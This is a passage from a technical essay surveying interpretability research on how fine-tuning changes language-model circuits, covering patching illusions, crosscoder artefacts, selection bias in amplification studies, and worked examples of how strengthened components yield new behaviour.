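Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how something similar can happen within one model when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, one computes

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues consider two kinds of direction that should make poor targets. A disconnected direction varies between the prompts, but nothing downstream reads it. A dormant direction could affect the output, but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either alone does nothing. The trouble comes from combining them:

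v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

If W is the matrix that reads h, then W v_disconnected = 0, and the patch gives

W h_patched = W h_B + ½ (v_disconnected · h_A − v_disconnected · h_B) W v_dormant

Activations along the disconnected direction differ between the prompts, and the dormant direction turns that difference into an effect on the output. The model normally uses neither direction for the task.

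Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs the third unit plus twice the second, so its output is always x. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. For an input of 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the vector to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Patching the third unit instead also gives 5.

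A real case occurs in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Researchers looked for where the model stores the order of the two names using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Patching a direction in the eighth MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores cut the effect to 13.5%, although patching that part alone had no effect. Many such combinations of ignored and active parts are possible, because the matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions and so must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions.

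Researchers disagree about whether this counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, and the former carrier into a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions. They argue, however, that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. That seems right to me as a description of the architecture, but calling the effect an illusion then depends on treating components as the natural units.

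Causal interventions often produce activations that the model would not produce naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper also measures such departures for three popular methods, including DAS. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Putting a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model carries the same risk, because the base model may never produce anything like them.

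### When a part has more effect than the whole

It is odd that one direction in GPT-2's MLP layer should do so much when the whole layer does so little. Tanyel and Ayvaz have an explanation that doesn't depend on dormant pathways. They prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, then, to first order,

effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For the MLP layer, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points (46.7 − 54.7 = −8).

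DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction just before the output to switch the sentiment of a film review. Patching it moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire review. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the direction's effect came close to that target across 14 models. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction isolates what the model uses. Researchers who patch a learned direction between two models should also report the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place.

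### Cleaner circles that don't carry the improvement

A failed patch doesn't prove that fine-tuning has moved a feature, either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model got 36.3% right. It represents numbers partly with periodic coordinates called Fourier features, which place numbers on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share a point.

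Todd and colleagues trained one LoRA on the correct answers, which raised accuracy to 71.9%. They trained a second LoRA just to move the model's representations of the starting month and the offset towards perfect circles. Its training included no answers, but it raised accuracy to 73.3%. Both LoRAs made the existing circles cleaner, which looks like a clear case of amplification.

Copying the cleaner circle coordinates into the base model at layer 18 raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The researchers then copied the directions in which the two models' activations differed most.

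| Directions copied into the base model | From the LoRA trained on answers | From the LoRA trained on circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Copying 64 random directions gave 37.2%. Todd and colleagues chose the successful directions by the size of the difference, not by its effect on the answer, so a training objective like that of DAS can't explain why those directions worked.

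Rotation can't explain why the circle patch failed. Each LoRA changed a single MLP layer near the bottom of the network, so every layer above layer 18 was identical in the two models and read the same directions. For the same reason, the success of the 64 directions is a weak test of the shared-basis assumption, which is more doubtful when fine-tuning also changes later layers.

The circle patch seems to have copied the wrong quantity. Its coordinates encode the starting month and the offset, whereas the 16 most important difference directions mostly encode their sum. When the researchers replaced an activation's values in those directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, the base model still answered 60.5% to 62.9% of questions correctly. Using the average for questions with the same offset gave only 22.2% to 38.5%. Cleaner circles may well have helped the model compute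 the sum, but by layer 18 most of the improvement was in the sum. A representation can therefore become sharper during fine-tuning without accounting for most of the improvement at a given layer.

### Learning to translate between the models

If fine-tuning has rotated the features, an obvious remedy is to learn the rotation and undo it before patching. A researcher can run both models on the same texts and find the rotation R that minimises

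Σ ‖R h_tuned − h_base‖²

In the 60-degree example, R would turn the signal back to (1, 0), and the patch would deliver all of it.

The translation can remove the difference under study. If the map is fitted on prompts from the task and is flexible enough to fit them perfectly, the translated activation is the base model's own activation, and patching it in changes nothing. Fitting the map on unrelated text or allowing only rotations reduces this problem. An unrestricted linear map could halve a signal that fine-tuning had doubled, which would hide the amplification, but a rotation can't change a vector's length.

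A close fit also does not guarantee that translated activations will work in the other model. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own activations, but substituting them at one layer reduced accuracy on multi-step questions from 8.8% to 0.3%. Rescaling the vectors to the right length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own activations did not change accuracy, so the replacement procedure itself did not cause the drop.

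These were separately trained models of different sizes, not a base model and its fine-tuned version, so the result is only weak evidence about whether fine-tuning preserves a basis. The larger model also got few questions right to begin with, and the smaller one may have had no useful information to add. More generally, even when two vectors have a cosine of 0.97, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other has about a quarter of that vector's length, and that part may be what distinguishes one prompt from another.

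### With a free enough map, any algorithm fits

A more flexible map would fit better, but it could also do the work that researchers attribute to the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied maps between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. Such a map counts as a good alignment if changing a variable changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. They prove that a perfect alignment exists between a network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

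- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and then select an activation that gives the required output. This works even if the network does not represent any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

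The last assumption excludes untrained networks, but in practice, Sutter and colleagues found the problem there too. Using a flexible nonlinear map, they perfectly aligned an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with Pythia models that had random weights. With linear maps, the alignment followed Pythia-410M's actual performance more closely during training and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

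The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but that map may not generalise. The learned nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map between a base model and its fine-tuned version should also have to work on material that was not used to train it. Researchers could also apply the untrained-network control here by fitting the same kind of map from the fine-tuned model to a network with random weights and checking whether patching through it works too.

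### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder doesn't need to assume that features keep their directions. It is a dictionary of features, called latents, that researchers train on the activations of both models at once. Each latent j has one activation strength f_j for a given text but a separate direction in each model, b_j in the base model and c_j in the chat model. Leaving out constant terms,

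h_base ≈ Σ f_j b_j

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j c_j

A single latent could represent a feature that had rotated by 60 degrees, with b = (1, 0) in the base model and c = (0.5, 0.87) in the chat model. If a latent's b is close to zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model, and earlier work interpreted these "chat-only" latents as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder and colleagues show that many of them are artefacts of the training penalty. To make the dictionary use few latents at a time, the original method adds a cost proportional to

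Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖)

This can make a shared feature look new in two ways. The first is complete shrinkage, in which the feature is weaker in the base model and the penalty shrinks its direction there to zero. As a simplified example, suppose training minimizes the squared error plus the direction's length. A feature with a length of 4 in the chat model shrinks to 3.5. With a length of 0.4 in the base model, it shrinks to zero, because any nonzero length would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. The feature would then appear to be new, although fine-tuning had only amplified it tenfold.

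In latent decoupling, the dictionary splits one shared feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose the feature has a length of 1 in both models and an activation strength of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for one shared latent and (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2 for two separate latents. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty does not favor the shared one.

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling, which measures how well a latent's chat direction explains the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. They apply it to the crosscoder's reconstruction to find decoupled features, and to its reconstruction error to find features lost to shrinkage.

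They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of texts. Two latents use more of that fixed number than one, which favours the shared version, and nothing directly pushes a direction's length towards zero.

In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Minder and colleagues compared them with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents passed. The latents that remained chat-only included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that structure a chat.

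These latents also affected behaviour. The researchers added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured in each response, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not identify the influential ones.

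The correction partly restores the shared-basis assumption, because latent scaling tests the base model for the chat direction. If a feature of unchanged strength had rotated by 60 degrees and the crosscoder had split it in two, the chat direction would explain the base model's version only half as well as the chat model's. That is the threshold Minder and colleagues use for decoupling, so a larger rotation could make an old feature look new. BatchTopK makes such splits less likely but doesn't rule them out.

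They also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a latent that fine-tuning created from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. Each latent has a separate direction for each model but only one activation strength, which the crosscoder computes from both models' activations, so it doesn't record separately when the base model and the chat model used the feature.

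## How the choice of task and model shapes the finding

In both case studies behind the amplification claim, the base model could already do its task. Llama-7B succeeded about two times in three, and GPT-2 small almost always did. A better method of comparing the base and fine-tuned models can't correct for this bias in what was compared. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that in such cases fine-tuning mainly enhances what is already there. They doubt that the finding carries over to models that start out doing badly, and poor performance is the usual reason for fine-tuning.

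### The selection argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Researchers can trace the circuit for a task reliably only if the base model succeeds at the task.
- A base model that succeeds at a task already has a working circuit for it.
- Fine-tuning a model that has a working circuit mostly strengthens that circuit.
- So studies will mostly find amplification, whatever fine-tuning does on the tasks they leave out.

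Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 100 tasks, and the base model can already do 40 of them. Amplification explains the improvement in 36 of those 40, but in only 12 of the other 60. Researchers who study only the 40 will find amplification in 90% of tasks, although the rate across all 100 is 48%. Each study could be right about its own task, but the results would not generalise to the full set.

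It's hard to dispute that a successful model has a working circuit, if "circuit" means the parts that produce the answer. A model that fails also has parts that produce its wrong answers, and a search will find them, but a circuit for the right answers is hard to find in a model that hardly gives any. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits throughout pretraining and describe those from early checkpoints, where performance was poor, as generally not meaningful. In the word-copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pythia-70m was right only 30% to 67% of the time, and several of its circuit measurements differed from those of the four larger models. Success is a matter of degree, though, and a logit difference can show a slight preference for the right answer in a model that seldom gives it.

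The weakest premise is that fine-tuning strengthens a working circuit rather than replacing it. Researchers can test this directly on tasks the base model already performs well.

### Tasks the base model has mastered

Some results at least partly support the premise. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studies what models do when the prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. Of the ten most important attention heads in each base model, eight or nine were still in the top ten after instruction tuning. Ablating five heads was enough to make the base models largely stop following the prompt, but the instruction-tuned models rarely followed it in the first place. The important heads mostly persisted, but the behaviour became rarer instead of being amplified.

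Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. If I(e) is the effect of edge e on the output, their circuit distance, before they rescale it to compare tasks, is

distance = Σ |I_after(e) − I_before(e)|, summed over all edges

Fine-tuning changed circuits less on tasks the model could already do well, as expected from the selection argument, but the changes were still large. The base model was over 85% accurate at choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, yet fine-tuning replaced many of the most important components. Circuits also changed a lot when the initial accuracy was 100%.

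The distance alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning replaced components or amplified them. Suppose two edges have effects of 1 and 2. If fine-tuning doubles both effects, the distance is 1 + 2 = 3. If it swaps their effects, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The replaced components are therefore better evidence against the premise than the distances.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* reports that on three tasks where Mistral-7B started with fairly high accuracy, only 18% to 24% of the fine-tuned model's 50 most influential components were also in the base model's top 50. That is far above chance among thousands of components, but much lower than the overlap in the conflict study. However, one study ranks whole heads while the other ranks each head's weight matrices separately, and the two used different training. A working circuit in the base model probably makes amplification more likely, but evidently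 doesn't guarantee it.

### Arithmetic the base model mostly gets wrong

Wang, Hu and colleagues chose tasks with more room for improvement. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia. In a typical prompt, they asked the model for only the result of "26 * 15 =". The table gives accuracy before and after training with a rank-32 LoRA.

| Task | Before | After |
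|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning improves accuracy a lot, but even the base model's 9.9% suggests some ability to add, because guessing among so many possible answers would almost never be right. These tasks cover cases where the base model starts with partial ability more than cases where it starts with almost none.

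To find circuits, the researchers scored each edge by an estimate of how much corrupting it would change the loss:

score = |(corrupted activation − clean activation) · average slope of the loss|

The average covers five points between the clean and corrupted activations. The circuit at each checkpoint consists of the top 5% of edges. Faithfulness was above 80% for most tasks throughout training. The lowest faithfulness on the five main tasks was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before training. With larger numbers, faithfulness stayed above 70%.

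Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits are valid despite the low accuracy. But faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces its own model's behavior, including its mistakes. If the base model outputs 360 for "26 * 15 =", a faithful circuit does too. Comparing that circuit with the fine-tuned one, which outputs 390, shows which edges changed between a wrong answer and a right one, but not whether the base circuit was a weak version of the fine-tuned one. An easy check would be to trace the base circuit separately on the problems the base model solves. For numbers up to 100, about 470 of the 1,000 problems set aside for testing should qualify.

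### Do the edges really change more than the nodes?

The main finding is that edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes (the components). The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits largely by reconnecting old components. Their change rate is

change rate = (1/n) × Σ (number changed from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit)

This rate averages the changes from step to step, so it counts an edge every time the edge enters or leaves the circuit. Suppose the initial circuit has 1,000 edges. At every odd checkpoint, 50 of them drop just below the cut-off and 50 others replace them, and at every even checkpoint the original 50 return. Each of ten steps then has 100 changes, so the rate is 10%, although the last circuit is identical to the first. Replacing 50 edges permanently in one of the ten steps would give a rate of 1%.

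Nodes would also look more stable than edges even if the edges changed at random. A 24-layer model has hundreds of nodes but vastly more edges, and a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. A head could lose 19 of its 20 edges and still count as unchanged.

The number of changes fell as training went on, which the researchers describe as the circuit converging. One would expect the same drop if the weights were settling, whether or not a new mechanism had formed. Comparing only the first and last circuits avoids counting edges that come and go during training. This comparison shows most of the changed edges in the middle layers and little change in the early ones, but the researchers present it as diagrams, without an overlap score.

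The best evidence that the edge changes are more than noise comes from using them to guide training. The researchers gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with giving it to five random layers. On the sequence task, accuracy was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with the random ones. The chosen layers also did better on every other task. Some of the advantage may come from the training settings, because the chosen layers usually had a higher learning rate, and the paper doesn't give the rate for the random ones. Even so, a ten-point gap is hard to explain if the edge changes were only noise.

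The arithmetic study's results conflict with the older case studies less than the paper suggests. Prakash and colleagues counted attention heads and found that most of the original ones remained after fine-tuning, and nodes were also the stable part in the arithmetic study. The two studies differ in both the task and the unit they count, so we can't attribute the contrast to the task alone. Running the arithmetic study's method on the box task would separate the two explanations.

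### The comparison with a random network

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested the circuits by altering 10% to 90% of the prompts, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or a plus to a minus, and then searching for the circuits again. They defined robustness as the Jaccard similarity between the edges of the original circuit and those of the new one. Although the pretrained model had low accuracy, its circuits were much more robust than those of a randomly initialised network.

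The stable edges are good evidence that pretraining produced some stable way of processing these arithmetic prompts, but not that the model was doing arithmetic. A model that read both numbers and gave an answer of about the right size could have equally stable edges. A circuit can evidently be consistent even when the model performs poorly. Li and Subramani found that circuits in OLMo-2-1B were most consistent across examples early in pretraining, and the model's accuracy stayed around chance for most of its training.

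Circuits for other tasks are a stricter baseline than a random network. The addition-and-subtraction circuit shared 357 of its top 1,000 edges with the multiplication-and-division circuit and 286 with the sequence circuit. To exceed this baseline, the circuits before and after fine-tuning would have to share more edges than that.

### Novel tasks or unfamiliar formats?

*Beyond Static Interpretability* reports that when a task is new to the model, the neurons that matter in the base model differ drastically from those that matter after fine-tuning. The evidence for this is indirect, because the overlap scores that compare the two models cover only familiar tasks. Direct evidence would strongly support the selection argument.

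Part of it comes from the method for predicting which neurons will matter. The researchers fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data to find the direction in which the weights start to move, then extrapolate K times as far:

predicted weights = θ + K × Δθ

For tasks with high initial accuracy, the predictions worked best with K between 0 and 10. For Boolean logic and arithmetic, where initial accuracy was near zero, they worked well with any K from 10 to 80. The weights seem to need larger changes on these tasks, but a large change could still strengthen the same neurons.

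The researchers also chose 20% of the neurons in several ways and trained only those.

| Neurons that training could change | Boolean logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| 20% that matter most in the base model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| 20% predicted to matter afterwards | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On Boolean logic, choosing which neurons to train by their importance in the base model worked no better than choosing at random. That fits the claim that the chosen neurons were the wrong ones. But training all the neurons gave the worst results, even though it left the right ones free to change, so the scores must partly reflect how easily each version trained.

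The tasks also may not have been entirely new to the model. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time on the arithmetic problems, which were multiple-choice with seven options, and about half the time on the true-or-false questions. An initial accuracy near zero suggests the model mostly wasn't giving the expected kind of answer. Fine-tuning may have taught it the answer format as well as, or instead of, the arithmetic.

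### Model size and the size of the update

The main findings come from small and medium-sized models.

| Finding | Size of models examined internally | Base model's behaviour on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Box lookup keeps most old heads | 7 billion | Well above chance |
| Name completion strengthens an old circuit | 0.12 billion | Nearly perfect |
| Arithmetic changes edges more than nodes | 1.4 to 6.7 billion | 10% to 47% right |
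| Mastered circuits move less | 7 to 8 billion | Varied by task |
| Hint-following heads predate fine-tuning | 2 to 14 billion | Common in plain text |
| A base-model direction controls backtracking | 8 billion | No backtracking measured |
| Truth and authorship are encoded but often misread | 4 to 12 billion | Mostly near chance on authorship |

Gupta and colleagues also measured behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, the one exception to the rise in hint-following after reinforcement learning. The effect of hints changed by −0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2. The update at 70B changed the weights 45 times less than the one at 8B, so the exception may be due to the smaller update rather than the model's size.

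A rough calculation shows how little the null result means. If the 8B model's rise of about 7.5 points were proportional to the size of the update, the 70B model's would be about 0.17 points, which is near the limit of what the test could detect. Proportionality is only an assumption, but researchers could check it by applying a fraction of the update to the 8B model:

θ(α) = θ_before + α(θ_after − θ_before)

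Setting α to 1/45 would shrink the smaller model's update by the same factor. If that model's response to hints also hardly changed, model size would not be needed to explain the 70B result.

The arithmetic study has a similar problem. OPT-6.7B, the largest of its three models, had the highest rates of node and edge change. But the models come from different families, and the researchers don't report how much fine-tuning changed the weights in each. The higher rates could come from OPT-6.7B's size, its architecture or a larger change to its weights.

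### What carries over between models

Tigges and colleagues give the best reason to think that circuits in small models are informative about larger ones. They traced the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of pretraining. On the Mary-and-John task, name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. The functions of individual heads then changed. In Pythia-160m, for example, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. But the steps of the algorithm stayed much the same during training and in the larger models.

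This suggests that an algorithm is more likely than a list of heads to survive further training. The study didn't include fine-tuning, though, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

Even on the Mary-and-John task, models of similar size can depend on different attention heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that the most important heads are name movers in GPT-2 small, heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia-1B, and heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in OLMo-1B. It recommends finding the circuit separately in each model. The two findings are compatible, because two models can follow the same steps but depend most on different ones.

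Architecture may matter more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share key and value weights. Qwen's circuits were more concentrated and more stable than Pythia's at similar sizes. In the larger Qwen models, the circuit for recalling facts narrowed to a single bottleneck. Many newer models share weights in this way, but the models in the two original case studies did not.

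The choice of checkpoints can also bias a comparison. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) measured how important each neuron was in two models whose layers send each token to only a few of many MLPs. Between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, the median correlation in neuron importance was 0.97 for one model and 0.85 for the other. It was above 0.99 in every later stage. A study that starts from an instruction-tuned model, such as the comparison of Foundation-Sec with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, will therefore tend to find that more was preserved than a study that starts from the base model.

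This evidence doesn't directly cover frontier models. The largest models in the table have 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks have answers of one word or one number. The selection argument gives a reason to expect more amplification in frontier models, because a stronger base model can already do more tasks. But developers may also train frontier models more heavily and target whatever the base model still can't do. I don't think the current evidence is enough to tell which effect is larger.

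### A fairer sample of tasks

To remove the bias, researchers would have to choose tasks before knowing how well the base model does on them, for example by drawing at random from the kinds of request in a published fine-tuning dataset. They could then sort the tasks into bands by the base model's accuracy above chance, using the best of several prompt formats so that a formatting failure doesn't pass for inability. With enough tasks in each band,

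overall rate = Σ (share of tasks in the band) × (rate of amplification in the band)

In the example of 100 tasks, this gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, the true rate.

In the lowest band, the difficulty is tracing the circuit in the base model. Researchers could find the circuit in the fine-tuned model, which can perform the task, and then measure the strength of each of its edges in the base model. They would still need to show that the base model slightly prefers the right answer and that ablating those edges removes the preference. Researchers should also report the size of the weight update in every band.

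Even this design leaves a confound, because tasks a base model does poorly on differ from easy ones in other ways. Researchers could avoid it by fine-tuning a series of Pythia's 154 published pretraining checkpoints on one task, with the same data and updates of similar size. The task and architecture would stay fixed while the starting ability varied, although later checkpoints would also have learned more in general. If the original circuit's share of the gain rose steeply with starting accuracy, the selection argument would hold for that task. If the share hardly changed, the tasks in the original case studies would be less of a problem than they look.

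## How changed weights on old components can produce new behaviour

Fine-tuning can enable a model to do a task the base model fails simply by strengthening parts the base model already has, because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how this can happen.

### Circuits that push opposite answers

Suppose one circuit adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, another adds 2.5 to the logit of a wrong one, and no other answer has a realistic chance. The probability of the right answer is

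e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^2.5) ≈ 0.38

A model that always gives its most probable answer gets this question wrong. If fine-tuning multiplies the output of the circuit for the right answer by 1.3, its push rises from 2 to 2.6 and that answer's probability rises to 0.52. The model now answers correctly, although every component does the same job as before.

If every prompt had these strengths, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100%. In practice, the strengths vary between prompts. Suppose the gap between the two pushes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning added 0.6 to every gap. Accuracy would then rise from 31% to 54%.

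Language models seem to settle some questions this way. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes heads that consistently push either towards a capital city the model has memorised or towards a different one named in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found two heads that strongly support the memorised fact against a false statement in the prompt. Ablating both reduced how often the model recalled the fact, from 4.13% to 0.65%. One of them is L10H7, the negative name mover from the Mary-and-John task. Both heads mainly attend to the false word, so they probably make the model more likely to recall the fact by lowering that word's score.

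*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) offers two explanations for such attention heads. They may suppress words that contradict what the model learned in training, or they may suppress copying from the prompt in general. If they suppress copying in general, strengthening them would make the model less likely to repeat false statements from the prompt, but also less likely to repeat true ones. The same change could then look like a new skill on one test and a lost skill on another.

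The closest match to the example among fine-tuned models comes from *Rewired or Gated?*, which gave models terse false statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The base models followed the statement 65% to 87% of the time, and their instruction-tuned versions 22% to 37%, although mostly the same heads mattered in both. The study scored each head's balance between the prompt and memory as

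S = (push towards prompt − push towards memory) / (sum of the sizes of both pushes)

The average score moved by less than 0.05 in each model family, on a scale from −1 to 1. In all 36 tests, amplifying or suppressing the heads shifted how often the models followed the prompt, and the shift was in the predicted direction. This fits a competition whose balance has changed, but the score S is a ratio, so it can't show how much the total push on each side changed. A head that pushed twice as hard in both directions would have the same score.

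The difference nearly disappeared when a longer passage presented the same false fact with supporting detail, and both versions followed the passage at least 88% of the time. Competition between the two answers may explain this. If the pushes towards them are 2.0 and 6.0, multiplying the weaker push by 1.3 raises its answer's probability only from 0.02 to 0.03. The same change in weights can therefore flip the answer to one prompt and have almost no effect on another.

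### Sharper attention

A head turns its matching scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If one of 100 tokens has a score of s and the rest have scores of 0, the weight on that token is

e^s / (e^s + 99)

Suppose an attention head reads 100 tokens, one with an attention score of 1 and the rest with scores of 0. The first token gets a weight of about 0.03 after the softmax, so the head's output is close to an average over all 100 tokens. Multiplying the head's query weights by 8 is enough to raise that token's score to 8 and its weight to about 0.97, and the head then retrieves mostly that one token.

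The weight changes most when the score is in the middle of its range. Raising the score from 3 to 5 increases the weight from 0.17 to 0.60, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds only about 0.03. The effect also depends on prompt length. In a 10,000-token prompt, a score of 8 gives a weight of only 0.23, so a fine-tuned model could seem to have learned to look things up only in short prompts.

Gupta and colleagues used the same arithmetic to scale attention to misleading hints. Adding ln λ to a token's score multiplies its weight by λ before the softmax normalises the weights. Their largest increase was fourfold, which added only 1.39 to the scores. By comparison, raising a score from 1 to 8 multiplies the weight before normalisation by about 1,100.

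### Long chains of steps

If a task has t steps and the model independently gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^t. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.98 increases success over 20 steps from about 1% to 67%. On a benchmark that scores only the final answer, the model would go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, but a researcher who studied one step would find the same operation failing 2% of the time instead of 20%.

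Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 3 steps when p is 0.80 and 34 steps when p is 0.98. The formula assumes that p is constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake.

Their own experiments show that real models violate these assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for a running total as new words arrived. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Later accuracy fell when the researchers put wrong totals into the chat history, and it was much higher when they made the whole history correct. Making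 each step more reliable therefore also leaves fewer errors in the history to disrupt later steps, so success may rise even more sharply than the formula predicts.

Sinha and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. R1 also uses a different method, writing out its reasoning before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more reliable step.

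### A link between two old heads

In the examples so far, the fine-tuned model does something that one of its parts already did. Composition is harder to classify because two heads together can do something that neither does alone.

Elhage and colleagues combine a head's query and key weights into one matrix, W_QK, and its value and output weights into another, W_OV. If x_i is the vector at the current token and x_j the vector at an earlier one, the matching score is x_i · W_QK x_j.

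Now suppose an earlier layer has a head that always attends to the previous token. At token j, it adds W_OV x_{j−1} to the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation and the head's effect on the current token, a matching head in a later layer computes

score(i, j) = x_i · W_QK (x_j + W_OV x_{j−1})

= x_i · W_QK x_j + x_i · W_QK W_OV x_{j−1}

The x_j term compares the current token with token j, and the x_{j−1} term compares it with the token before j. The product W_QK W_OV acts as a connection between the two heads, although the model doesn't store it. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They call this case K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. That output can also enter through the queries (Q-composition), which likewise affects where the later head attends, or through the values (V-composition), which affects what information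 that head moves.

Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and, later, "Mr" again. The matching head can attend to 100 earlier tokens. The earlier "Mr" has a score of 6 because it is the same word. The score for "Dursley" depends on the link to the previous-token head, and the other 98 tokens have scores of 0.

| Link between the heads | Score of earlier "Mr" | Score of "Dursley" | Attention to "Mr" | Attention to "Dursley" |
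|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Strong | 6 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

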